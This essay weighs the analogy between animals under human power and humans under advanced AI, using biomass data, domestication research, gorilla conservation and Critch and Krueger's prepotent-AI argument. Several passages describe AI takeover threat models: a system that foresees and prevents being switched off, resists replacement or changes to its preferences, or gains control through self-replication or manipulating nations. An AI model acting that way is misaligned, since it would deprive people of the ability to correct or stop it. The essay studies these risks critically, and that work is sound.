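# Domesticated Animals and Human Dominance of Nature as Analogies for Human Dependence on AI

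## What the analogy claims and how to test it

People who write about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the future position of humans with the present position of other animals. Humans decide how much forest gorillas have to live in, how many horses there are and how long a chicken lives. If AI systems came to surpass humans as humans surpass other species, human lives might likewise depend on what those systems do. The English writer Samuel Butler made this comparison as early as 1863. Most people who use it today mean it as a warning, but it can also be reassuring, since some animals under human power are numerous and well fed.

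Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave the warning its usual name, the "second species" argument. Humans control the world because of their intelligence, so if they build AI systems that exceed them at the tasks by which they keep that control, they may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Carlsmith (2024), in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reduces the argument to a premise and a conclusion. The premise is that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with something like the full range of human mental abilities, would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is that this is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a picture that prompts a judgement without proving it. The argument has to be written out in full to find its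 gaps.

### The argument in steps

A version that covers farm animals and pets as well as wild ones runs as follows.

1. Humans became more capable than other species.
2. The survival of other species came to rest on human choices.
3. Some species became unable to live without human care.
4. AI may become more capable than humans.
5. So humans may come to stand towards AI as one of these groups of animals now stands towards humans.

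"Capable" here means able to prevail. When humans and another species compete for land, humans usually get it. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an entry in a wiki on arguments about AI risk, attributes this dominance to superior cognitive abilities and then lists objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them. Calculators are better at arithmetic than any human but have no power over people. And human power may come less from individual brains than from culture, the knowledge that people store and pass on.

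The elephant example shows that greater intelligence does not by itself confer control, but intelligence may still have played a part in the human case, where one species controls the fate of elephants and moths alike. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, gives a reply that also applies to the calculator example. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but this has not improved their position. A species can therefore dominate without leading in every mental skill, and a lead in one skill may bring no power. The point about culture is harder to set aside because it changes what to look for in AI. If human power came from pooling knowledge across many people and generations, a single brilliant machine may matter less than a large population of machines that copy themselves and share what they learn. Ngo expects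 such interactions among AI systems to be important.

Step 4 is a forecast. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI described in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) a system that carries out well-defined research tasks a few days long under human direction, while people still set the research priorities.

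### Exposure and dependence

Step 5 leaves open the important question of which group of animals humans would resemble. A caretaker is the more capable party in a relationship, whose actions decide whether the other survives, and it need not be kind. A company that fells a forest, for example, is the caretaker of whatever lives there. Exposure means that a species' fate rests on the caretaker's choices, although the species could live without the caretaker. Russell describes exposure when he writes of chimpanzees and other species that "survive only because we deign to allow it". Dependence means that a population would shrink or die out if the caretaker stopped helping.

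We can tell the two apart by asking what would happen if the caretaker vanished. Gorillas would probably do better without humans, while broiler chickens, the fast-growing birds that farmers raise for meat, would die. We have to imagine the caretaker's harm ending along with its help, because a species that could live well without the caretaker may still decline if only the help stops.

Ecologists can sometimes observe roughly what happens to animals when people leave. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, cite a study that set camera traps over 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms. The cameras recorded cats only at farms still in use. The cats may have moved away from the abandoned farms rather than died there, but they did not stay without people. Dependence can also vary within a species. Most polecats around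 farms and rubbish dumps come for the plentiful prey and could manage elsewhere, but in the coldest parts of their range they need warm buildings to survive the winter. Dependence can also develop even if the animal itself does not change. Lord and colleagues note that western honeybees, which nest in both hollow trees and human structures, would come to need the structures if people destroyed their native habitat and the bees could find no other. Humans could likewise become dependent on AI without any biological change, by losing whatever they had used before.

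The gorilla and broiler analogies therefore support different conclusions about AI. If humans were exposed to more capable systems, as gorillas are to humans, they could in principle protect themselves by keeping those systems from existing or acting, but this would be difficult to do. Russell argues that people could not "just switch it off", because a superintelligent system would foresee the attempt and prevent it. If humans depended on AI, as broilers depend on humans, they might be able to switch it off but might die as a result.

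### What domestication is

For this comparison, domestication means a lasting relationship in which one species controls the reproduction and living conditions of another, and so changes it over generations. Not everyone uses the word this way. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) collected some fifty published definitions and found nine conditions that some include and others omit, among them heritable change, benefit to humans, deliberate breeding, control and ownership. Definitions based on control are common. *Domestication of the Dromedary Revisited and Its Consequences for Legislation*, for instance, uses one in which humans take over the reproduction and care of other organisms, across many generations, to secure a steady supply of what those organisms provide.

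Lord and colleagues define domestication as evolution in response to an environment that human activity has created, and they reject control as the criterion. In their account, a domestic population is one that cannot sustain itself outside such an environment. Horses are therefore not domestic, because free-living herds maintain their numbers, but bedbugs probably are. This definition is precise and checkable, but it is close to a definition of dependence, and for thinking about AI it is better to distinguish dependence from control. AI could control humans who are still able to live without it, as breeders control horses, or humans could depend on AI that does not control them, as bedbugs depend on human buildings.

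Whether the word "domestication" can apply to humans also depends on its definition. Lord and colleagues reserve it for relationships between humans and a non-human population, so by their definition nothing could domesticate people. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, defines it more broadly as a relationship in which one species controls the fitness of another to gain resources or services. Insects can do this too, and the standard example is ants that farm fungi. The choice of definition doesn't affect the future of humans, but the broader one shows that the relationship can be described without mentioning people, which an analogy with AI requires.

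Animals have become domesticated by three routes, which biologists call the commensal, prey and directed pathways. On the commensal pathway, wild animals enter human settlements, usually for food, and grow used to people. *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* gives wolves as the example. On the prey pathway, hunters begin to manage the herds they hunt and gradually come to breed them. Sheep, goats and cattle were domesticated this way between 10,500 and 10,000 years ago, according to *Genomic analyses suggest adaptive differentiation of northern European native cattle breeds*. On the directed pathway, the most recent and the only deliberate one, people who already know what domestication is capture a wild species, such as the mink or the silver fox, and breed it.

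So two of the three routes began without anyone intending the result, and how humans used an animal could change long after the relationship had formed. Dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, and Lord and colleagues report that more than 500 years passed before people regularly ate the birds. We can therefore infer little about the later terms of a relationship from an early period of easy coexistence.

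### How to judge an argument by analogy

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The two are alike in certain known respects and the source has some further feature, so the target probably or plausibly has it too. Here the source is animals under humans, the target is humans under AI, and the further feature is exposure, dependence or survival, depending on who is arguing. Advanced AI is a field that people do not yet understand well enough for stronger kinds of argument. Easwaran, in a review of Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that people turn to analogies in such fields, and that these arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones.

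Counting similarities and subtracting differences is a poor way to grade an analogy. As Bartha explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion, and some count against it. For example, biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is cold like Antarctica, but 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer, so a count of similarities would favour life on Mars now. But cold makes life less likely, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, so ancient Mars is the better candidate even though it resembled Antarctica less.

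The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that a good analogy meets two conditions. The known similarities are causally related to the feature being inferred, and no essential part of that causal story fails in the target. Physicists had reasoned about heat as if it were a flowing fluid. On Hesse's view, this analogy failed when they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved, because conservation was central to how fluids flow. Bartha thinks her conditions are slightly too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed a dozen properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and correctly inferred that pointed rods would attract lightning too, although no causal link between those properties and the attraction was known. Bartha's own two conditions keep the core of Hesse's. The source must have a clear connection between the similarities and the result, and there must be reason to think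 that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. Which differences are critical depends on the inference. AI systems differ greatly from any animal in that they run on silicon and do not breed, but this does not obviously affect who would prevail in a conflict.

Other differences do affect the inference. Ngo points out that humans became dominant not through intelligence alone but also through a relentless drive to survive and thrive. An AI system without a comparable drive could exceed humans in every skill and still leave them in charge. His version of the argument therefore depends on AI systems pursuing large-scale goals of their own, which is the premise he is least confident in. Carlsmith's quip that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans points to a second difference. People build AI systems and choose how to train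 them, while no ape had such influence over human evolution. Whether this difference defeats the inference depends on how well the builders can control what they build. Russell holds that people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly, and Ngo holds that the existing tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate. If they are right, the builders' influence is too weak to block the conclusion unless the tools improve enough.

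Arguments by analogy also differ in how much they have to prove. Some aim to show that a conclusion is likely, others only that it deserves investigation, and Bartha advises keeping these aims apart. Carlsmith clearly aims only to show that the conclusion deserves investigation. Someone who uses what happened to other species to put a probability on human extinction is arguing that a conclusion is likely, which takes much more support. Adding more animals may not help, because several analogies strengthen a case when they support the same conclusion, and gorillas and broiler chickens support different ones.

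### Why a caretaker keeps a species alive

If an analogy carries over causes, the most important one is whatever leads the caretaker to let the weaker species live. For an AI system, this "reason" could be anything in its objectives, or in the instructions of the people who run it, that results in actions that keep humans alive. It need not be a feeling or a belief. Humans have kept animals alive for several reasons, and sometimes without having a reason.

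- None. The caretaker pursues other ends, and the species survives where those ends happen to leave it room. Much of the world's wildlife lives on these terms. For humans they may be poor terms, if Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, are right that most potential future states of the Earth would be unsurvivable for them.
- Moral or legal value. The caretaker holds that the species ought to exist, or follows a rule that protects it. Gorillas are the clearest case.
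- Work. The species does something the caretaker wants done, as horses and honeybees do.
- Product. The caretaker wants what the animal's body yields, such as the meat of broiler chickens or the thread of silkworms.
- Affection. The caretaker likes the animal's company. Dogs owe much of their position to this.

Each of these animals illustrates one main reason for keeping an animal, though others can also apply. A sheepdog works, but its owner is also fond of it, and laws protect some horses that no longer pull anything. Because one reason matters most in each case, we can ask how far the animal's safety depends on it and whether an AI system would have the same reason to keep humans.

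## Wild animals on a planet changed by humans

Most wild animals live in the space that farms, towns and plantations have left them, or have adapted to living among people. In the analogy with AI, they show what human life could be like under an indifferent caretaker.

### How much wildlife is left

Ecologists compare species of very different sizes by their biomass, the combined mass of all living members of a group. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated the biomass of all life, measured as the mass of carbon in organisms. They estimated that humans contain about 0.06 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon, livestock 0.1 and all wild mammals 0.007. Domestic poultry weigh roughly three times as much as wild birds. Humans and livestock together outweigh all other vertebrates except fish.

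Humans make up a small share of life on Earth by mass. All animals together contain about 2 gigatonnes of carbon, most of it in fish and in arthropods such as insects and crustaceans, while plants contain 450. One species of Antarctic krill weighs nearly as much as humanity, and so do the world's termites. Neither controls the fate of other species as humans do, so biomass shows some effects of human power but does not measure that power. Multiplying a species' mass by the distance it travels in a year comes closer to measuring its activity. By this measure, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* that humans move about 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, wild birds and land arthropods together. Human walking alone is about six times the combined movement of those animals.

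*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) gives more detailed estimates for mammals, in live weight rather than carbon. It estimates that wild land mammals weigh 20 million tonnes, or about 3 kilograms for each person alive, and marine mammals 40 million tonnes. Livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and humans 390 million. On these figures, wild animals make up less than 6 per cent of the world's mammals by weight.

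Nobody has counted most of those animals, so the team estimated their numbers, as Clark (2023) explains in *The most abundant mammals on Earth*. For 382 species, it took population totals from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's catalogue of extinction risk. Those totals come from aerial surveys, dung counts and sometimes guesses. The team divided each total by an area to get a population density, then fitted a statistical model that predicts density from traits such as body mass, range size, generation time and position in the food chain. It used the model to predict densities for 4,805 species that had no totals, then multiplied each density by the size of the species' range. To convert numbers of animals into tonnes, it assumed that 60 per cent of every population are adults and that an adult weighs twice as much as a juvenile.

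Clark expects the errors to be "massive" and doubts that they cancel out in the global sum. Greenspoon and colleagues give a range of 13 to 38 million tonnes for wild land mammals and 20 to 80 million for marine ones. Critics proposed multiplying densities measured in the field by range size, which gives a much higher figure. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, repeated the critics' calculation and got about 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. They answered that field researchers tend to work where animals are plentiful, so the densities they measure do not hold across a species' whole range. The critics' method implies that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber people in Australia by 20 to 1. The dispute matters a great deal for conservation but little for the comparison with AI, because wild land mammals would weigh less than a sixth as much as livestock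 even if they weighed five times as much as the 2023 estimate.

Estimates of past biomass are even less certain. The same research group has extended its series back to 1850. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the biomass of wild mammals has since fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while that of humans and domesticated animals has risen to a combined 1.1 billion. Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025), a press release on the same work, says more cautiously that wild mammal biomass has "more than halved" and advises care with nineteenth-century data.

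Bar-On and colleagues estimate that, over a longer period, the biomass of wild land mammals has fallen about sevenfold. They measure this decline from before a wave of extinctions between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago that eliminated about half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms. Human activity contributed to those extinctions. The starting value is uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes media and environmental groups for largely ignoring this.

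Far fewer species have disappeared than these losses of biomass might suggest. According to *Circling the drain*, just under 700 vertebrate species have gone extinct, or extinct in the wild, in the last 520 years of records. That is about 1 per cent of known vertebrates, although many other species, especially small invertebrates, have surely vanished unrecorded. Many more are at risk, including roughly a quarter of mammal species. The Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) puts the current rate at more than 100 extinctions per million species-years, or more than 100 a year for every million species, compared with the report's safe limit of 10.

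### Harm as a side effect

People caused some of these losses by deliberately killing animals. The total mass of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million, a decline the Weizmann Institute attributes to industrial hunting, mainly in the mid-twentieth century. Governments banned commercial hunting of the great whales about 40 years ago, but the populations are still far from full recovery, so a caretaker's change of mind may come too late to undo much of the damage.

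On land, much of the harm comes from how people use the places where animals live. One measure of this is how much plant growth people leave for other species. Net primary production is the plant matter that grows in a year, excluding what plants burn for their own energy, and nearly all land animals live on it directly or indirectly. People leave less of it for wildlife when they harvest plants or use land in ways that reduce plant growth, such as building a car park. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) added these two losses together for every part of the world's land. In 2020 they came to 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon, or 19 per cent of the 62.3 billion tonnes that would have grown without human land use.

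| Land use in 2020 | Area (million km²) | Share of land counted | Share of all plant growth that people appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 15.7 | 12% | 50% |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 36% | 29% |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 15% | 14% |
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 1% | 6% |

The remaining 36 per cent of the land is wilderness, some of it too cold or dry for much to grow. Farming covers nearly half of the land and accounts for about four-fifths of the plant growth that people take, while towns and roads cover very little. On cropland, people take 68 per cent of what would otherwise have grown. On grazing land they take 15 per cent, which leaves more for wild animals on each square kilometre, but grazing land covers three times the area of cropland.

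The Planetary Health Check gives a higher overall figure, 30 per cent. Richardson, who worked on the estimate, explained in the trade magazine Lab Manager that it compares present human use with the energy available to other life before the Industrial Revolution. Matej and colleagues compare human use with what would grow today if nobody used the land. The different baselines may explain part of the gap.

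The ivory-billed woodpecker shows how a change in land use can wipe out a species that nobody set out to destroy. It lived in old swamp forests in the south-eastern United States and fed largely on beetle larvae under the bark of dying trees. From the late nineteenth century, loggers cut down most of those forests. Collectors also shot some of the birds, but the loss of old trees deprived them of food and nesting sites. By the late 1930s the best-known remaining population lived in the Singer Tract in Louisiana, where a lumber company held the logging rights and kept cutting despite appeals from conservationists. The last sighting that ornithologists generally accept was of a single bird there in 1944, and farmers later grew soybeans on much of the land.

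The lumber company wanted timber and the farmers wanted soybeans. Neither gained anything from the birds' deaths, and both would presumably have done the same if the forest had held no woodpeckers. This part of the analogy carries over most easily to AI. A more capable party can cause this kind of harm simply because it has a use for the same land, water or energy, without any hostility toward the victim or interest in it.

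### Prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger compare AI's potential effect on the planet with humanity's. They call an AI system prepotent if its deployment would transform Earth at least as much as humanity has and humans would be unable to stop the transformation.

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
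- Humans could not stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed to try. Redirecting it does not count as stopping it.

Humans roughly meet both conditions from the point of view of other large animals. Deer can eat crops and wolves can kill sheep, but neither could end farming.

Many AI systems could meet either condition without a common plan. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, which may have different makers and may compete with one another. Humans transformed the Earth in a similarly uncoordinated way. Millions of farmers each decided what to do with their own fields, and livestock came to outweigh wild land mammals thirtyfold without any person or government deciding that they should. Many AI systems might likewise become unstoppable together even if people could switch off any one of them.

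Critch and Krueger think it is probably possible to build prepotent AI, since there is no obvious reason why a product of evolution should be impossible to surpass at controlling its surroundings. One of three capabilities they say might be enough is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. Of the three, it is the closest to how humans overtook other animals. OpenAI's research system, which still works under human direction, is well short of it.

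Replication speed is an AI system's ability to copy itself and use up physical resources faster than people can intervene. A virus is analogous, since it can kill a large animal without being intelligent in any ordinary sense, as long as it gets past the immune system. Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite as a precedent the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to the influence of one man's words. Humans did not take habitat from wild animals by persuading them, so the history of wildlife gives little idea of how likely an AI system is to gain control this way.

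### The human fragility argument

A prepotent system might change the Earth in ways that suit people, so it is not dangerous by definition. Critch and Krueger's human fragility argument is meant to show why such changes would be unlikely to happen by luck.

1. Humans can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions. They need oxygen in the air, liquid water, tolerable temperatures, suitable air pressure, low radiation, an absence of many poisons, and complex food that they can digest.
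2. Machines can work in a much wider range. Engineers already build them for the deep sea, for space and for Mars, places that humans can visit only with machines to keep them alive.
3. A prepotent system would, by definition, change the whole Earth, and humans could not stop it.
4. Changes that people survive at first may build up over time until one of the necessary conditions fails.
5. Any particular failure is unlikely, but there are many possible failures, so the chance that at least one occurs is much higher.
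6. A prepotent system that nobody has tried to make safe would therefore probably leave the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

The second step removes a possible safeguard. If AI hardware needed breathable air and mild weather, a system that preserved itself would also preserve those conditions for people. A system whose hardware can run on Mars doesn't have that reason to preserve them.

The fifth step works best if the seven conditions in the first step can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. If a single cause would make all seven fail or none, the chance stays at 10 per cent. To some extent the conditions can fail separately. For example, a process that used up fresh water need not affect the oxygen in the air, and losing either would kill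 people.

### Would real systems be arbitrary?

Critch and Krueger say that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. But companies train AI systems on tasks that people want done, test them and discard many that fail, so their selection isn't random. A system that visibly harmed its users would be hard to sell. Companies also start from an Earth where humans already live, an advantage that a random planet lacks.

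Critch and Krueger limit their conclusion to systems that nobody has tried to make safe. They say that more and better-coordinated effort would reduce the risk, but they don't estimate by how much. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked, but also research on organisations that have run hazardous technology for decades without incident. They also ask why anyone would take the risk when useful AI that people can still stop may be available. Their argument therefore establishes at most what would happen by default, and estimating the probability of extinction also requires an estimate of how careful developers will be.

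For thousands of years, farmers have successfully selected crops for higher yields without considering the effect on woodpeckers. AI developers have more reason to consider effects on people, who are their customers. But they can select only against harms that appear in testing or early use, and the fourth step of the argument concerns harms that build up slowly.

There may also be no single developer doing the selecting. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, a group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the system finds the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Each group might have tested its own work thoroughly, but neither would have tested the combination. Selection by people is thus a good reason to doubt that a real system would be as dangerous as an arbitrary one, but a weaker reason to expect it to be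 safe.

### What the surviving species show

The history of wildlife suggests another objection. By definition, a prepotent AI would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and most species have survived humanity's transformation so far. Some do well. White-tailed deer and wild boar are among the largest contributors to the biomass of wild land mammals, and both can live close to farms and suburbs. Rats and crows live in the middle of cities. If a prepotent AI changed the Earth only as much as humanity has, humans might be among the survivors, but the definition sets no upper limit on the change.

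One reply is that humans need more specific conditions than rats or crows do. Those animals eat almost anything, and rats can breed within a few months of birth. Humans take well over a decade to mature and usually have one child at a time. Most human adults also weigh more than 40 kilograms, and about half of the land mammal species above that weight died out.

This reply is only partly convincing. It also goes beyond Critch and Krueger, who compare humans with machines rather than with other animals. Few wild mammals have as wide a range as humans, who can live in deserts and the Arctic because they have clothing, buildings and stored food. But maintaining these requires land, energy and materials that a prepotent system might take for other uses. Small groups that hunt or farm for themselves might survive this. The billions of people who depend on modern agriculture would be in much greater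 danger.

A better reply is that rats and crows could survive because humans live on the same planet and breathe the same air. Even as humans changed forests and rivers, they had a strong interest in keeping the Earth habitable for creatures much like themselves, and other species benefited without anyone intending it. Machines do not need those conditions, so they would not provide the same protection. The survival of wildlife under humans is therefore weaker evidence that humans would survive under AI than it first appears.

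Even that protection has been unreliable. Globaia's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), a companion to this year's Planetary Health Check, reports that humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", the limits on how far people can safely disturb the natural systems that keep the Earth liveable. The Potsdam Institute's *60 percent of the world's land area is in a precarious state* (2025) reports that 38 per cent of land is in the high-risk zone for one of these boundaries, which concerns the ability of plant life to sustain the systems that depend on it. Crossing a boundary does not make the planet uninhabitable, but humans have exceeded these limits even though they know they depend on the systems involved. An AI system with no such dependence would need some other reason to keep within the limits, most likely one that people had managed to build into it.

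Survival as a species is a low standard. Critch and Krueger consider only extinction because it is easier to define and agree on than other catastrophes. The surviving wild species count against the idea that any unstoppable transformation would wipe humans out, but they are much less reassuring about what would happen to most people. Wild mammals have lost more than half of their biomass since 1850, although nearly all of their species still exist. A loss on that scale among humans would mean billions of deaths without extinction.

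## Gorillas kept alive by human protection

Like many large wild animals, gorillas have lost forest to people, but some people have worked hard to keep them alive. That work reversed the decline of the mountain gorillas of central Africa. Gorillas also appear in one of the best-known comparisons in writing about AI risk.

### The gorilla problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the comparison in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, he writes, but humans have cleverer brains, and this "modest advantage in general intelligence" led them to develop language, technology and complex societies. The fate of gorillas therefore "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves". If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way.

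This claim is about who would decide what happens to humans, and it leaves open what they would decide. WUNC (2014), a public radio station that carried an early discussion of the book, put it more strongly, saying that gorillas depend on human goodwill. But poachers and park rangers both have power over gorillas, and only the rangers use it to protect them.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the comparison the "gorilla problem". According to a review in The Next Web, he asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and their autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. A species can have some autonomy without supremacy. Gorillas in a well-run national park feed, travel and mate much as they like, but they have no say over whether the park continues to exist.

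Russell still uses the comparison. Podcasts Distilled's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a summary of a December 2025 interview, lists the gorilla problem among its topics. In February 2026, according to Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026), he warned at a summit in New Delhi that AI systems might take control, with human civilisation as collateral damage. He also poses the problem without mentioning animals, as in an interview reported in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, where he asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

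In September 2026 he used chimpanzees to make a different point, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He argued that chimpanzees could not explain how humans might make them extinct, because they cannot conceive of things like nuclear weapons, and that people might likewise fail to understand a threat from superintelligent AI until it was too late. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the risk because nobody can describe exactly how a takeover would happen, but it does not make a takeover more likely. The example is also a little misleading, because hunting, disease and deforestation have harmed chimpanzees most. Chimpanzees can see a hunter or a felled tree, even if they cannot understand the reasons or do much to stop the harm.

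### What happened to gorillas

Of the four subspecies of gorilla, western lowland gorillas are by far the most numerous. Estimates from the 2010s put their population at more than 300,000, but falling by 2 or 3 per cent a year, mainly because of hunting and Ebola. Perhaps 300 Cross River gorillas remain, in scattered patches of forest on the Nigeria-Cameroon border. Grauer's gorillas, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, fell from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s to several thousand, as war spread guns through the region and miners in the forest hunted for meat.

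Mountain gorillas are the exception. *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas* put their number in 2019 at slightly over 1,000 and rising. They all live in two isolated forests, one on the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and the other in Uganda's Bwindi Impenetrable National Park.

*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) traces the population's history. A census in 1971 found 275 gorillas, and ten years of poaching and habitat destruction reduced them to 254. Conservationists then stepped up law enforcement and local education, set up a veterinary service and began to accustom gorillas to tourists. The population reached 320 by 1989 and 380 by 2003, despite civil war in the region.

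People in the area do not traditionally eat gorillas, and some of the harm is accidental, as when a gorilla steps into a snare that a poacher set for antelope. But people have also killed gorillas on purpose. Robbins and colleagues recorded 26 killings among closely watched gorillas. Three were in snares, militias shot 15, and villagers or poachers killed 8, for reasons that included capturing gorillas for the pet trade and stopping them from raiding crops.

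### How much protection they need

Robbins and colleagues compared two levels of protection within the same population. Rangers patrol the whole Virunga forest and remove more than 1,500 snares a year. A team of field staff also stays throughout the day with each group of habituated gorillas (those used to people), and vets treat group members with life-threatening injuries or illnesses. By the time of the study, about 70 per cent of the population received this extra protection.

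Guarded groups grew from 30 gorillas in 1967 to 339 at the end of 2008, or 6.6 per cent a year, but this overstates the benefit of guarding because part of the increase came from 122 gorillas that people habituated during that period. Other gorillas moved between guarded and unguarded groups. To account for both, the researchers modelled each population month by month. They assumed a constant growth rate, added the gorillas that joined and subtracted those that left, then searched for the rate that produced the number observed at the end.

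The guarded gorilla population grew by 4.1 per cent a year, while the population protected only by ordinary patrols declined by 0.7 per cent. At those rates, the guarded population would double in about 17 years and the other would halve in about a century.

The team also looked for other explanations. Some groups had more than ten times as much food per square metre as others, and groups ranged from 2 to 65 members, but neither difference had a detectable effect on how well females reproduced. Chance variation in births and deaths was also too small to explain the gap in growth. Gorillas weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of group, so guarded groups may have lived in safer places to begin with. But guarded groups grew faster in all five intervals between censuses, which makes better protection the most likely cause.

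Vets treated guarded gorillas 112 times. If all the treated animals had died, the growth rate would have been 2.2 per cent, so veterinary care could account for up to 40 per cent of the gap. Robbins and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to the guards, who protected the gorillas from poachers. The guards also found the animals that needed treatment.

The Virungas had more than 50 field staff for every 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. Across the whole forest, that meant at least 225 people looking after fewer than 400 gorillas. Tourism helped to pay the staff. Nearly 20,000 tourists visited Rwanda's habituated groups in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million. Robbins and colleagues think wartime losses would have been far greater if the armed groups and local communities had not recognised the value of tourism. Many people protect gorillas because they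 think the species ought to exist, but even here protection depends partly on income.

The recovery has brought new problems. According to *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas*, the growing population has little room to expand, and its low genetic diversity makes it especially sensitive to disease. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* suggests that parasitic worms may already be limiting gorilla numbers where the animals live close together. Protecting a species in a small space may require its caretaker to keep finding new ways to help it.

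### Needing help against the caretaker

Biologists call a wild species conservation-reliant if it needs continuing human management to persist. This management can include controlling predators, maintaining habitat or, as with mountain gorillas, posting guards. Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) calculated that 84 per cent of the species listed under the US Endangered Species Act are conservation-reliant. *Conservation-Reliant Species* (Goble, Wiens and colleagues, 2012) specifies that the figure refers to listed species with recovery plans. These species were already at risk of extinction, so the figure does not mean that most wildlife needs such management.

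These species will still need help after their numbers recover, because the threats to them will remain. Scott and colleagues warn that the task could be overwhelming if the listed species are typical of the many more thought to be at risk. Che-Castaldo, Crouse and colleagues add that funding in the United States is insufficient and very uneven, and that the number of species that qualify for listing is probably at least ten times the number listed. Few species are likely to get as much care as mountain gorillas do.

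Gorillas rely on conservation mostly because they need people to protect them from other people. If all humans vanished, the rangers and vets would be gone, but so would the snares and militias, and the forest could spread back over the surrounding farms. The gorillas would still be few and inbred, but they find their own food and raise their own young.

Humans could come to depend on AI in a similar way. Suppose some AI systems attacked computer networks or helped people make biological weapons, and only other AI systems were fast enough to stop them. People would need the defending systems to survive, even if they could still grow food and run hospitals without AI. Switching off the defenders would be disastrous unless people could also switch off the attackers.

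### What gorillas could not do

The clearest objection to the gorilla comparison is that humans design AI, as Carlsmith's quip about chimpanzees inventing humans suggests. Campanella (2024), retelling the gorilla problem, writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago "by pure chance". Those ancestors did not choose what humans would want, test early versions or decide when to stop. Bostrom grants the point in the same preface as the comparison. He says humans have one advantage, that "we get to build the stuff", and could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values. Russell observes in *Human Compatible* that people have some say over AI, which they would not have over the arrival of aliens.

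Both nevertheless think this advantage could easily be wasted. Bostrom expects controlling a superintelligence to be difficult, and thinks people will probably get only one attempt, because an unfriendly system would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. His book opens with a fable in which sparrows decide to raise an owl to help them build nests. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame owls first. The others reply that finding an owl egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind to work out how to tame owls soon find this hard without an owl to practise on.

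Today's developers are in a better position than those sparrows because they can study AI systems that are not yet powerful enough to take over. What they learn may not apply to much more capable systems, but studying current ones gives them a chance to find mistakes early. The objection is therefore strongest if AI improves gradually and developers act on what they find, and weaker if capabilities increase suddenly or competition pushes companies to release systems they do not understand.

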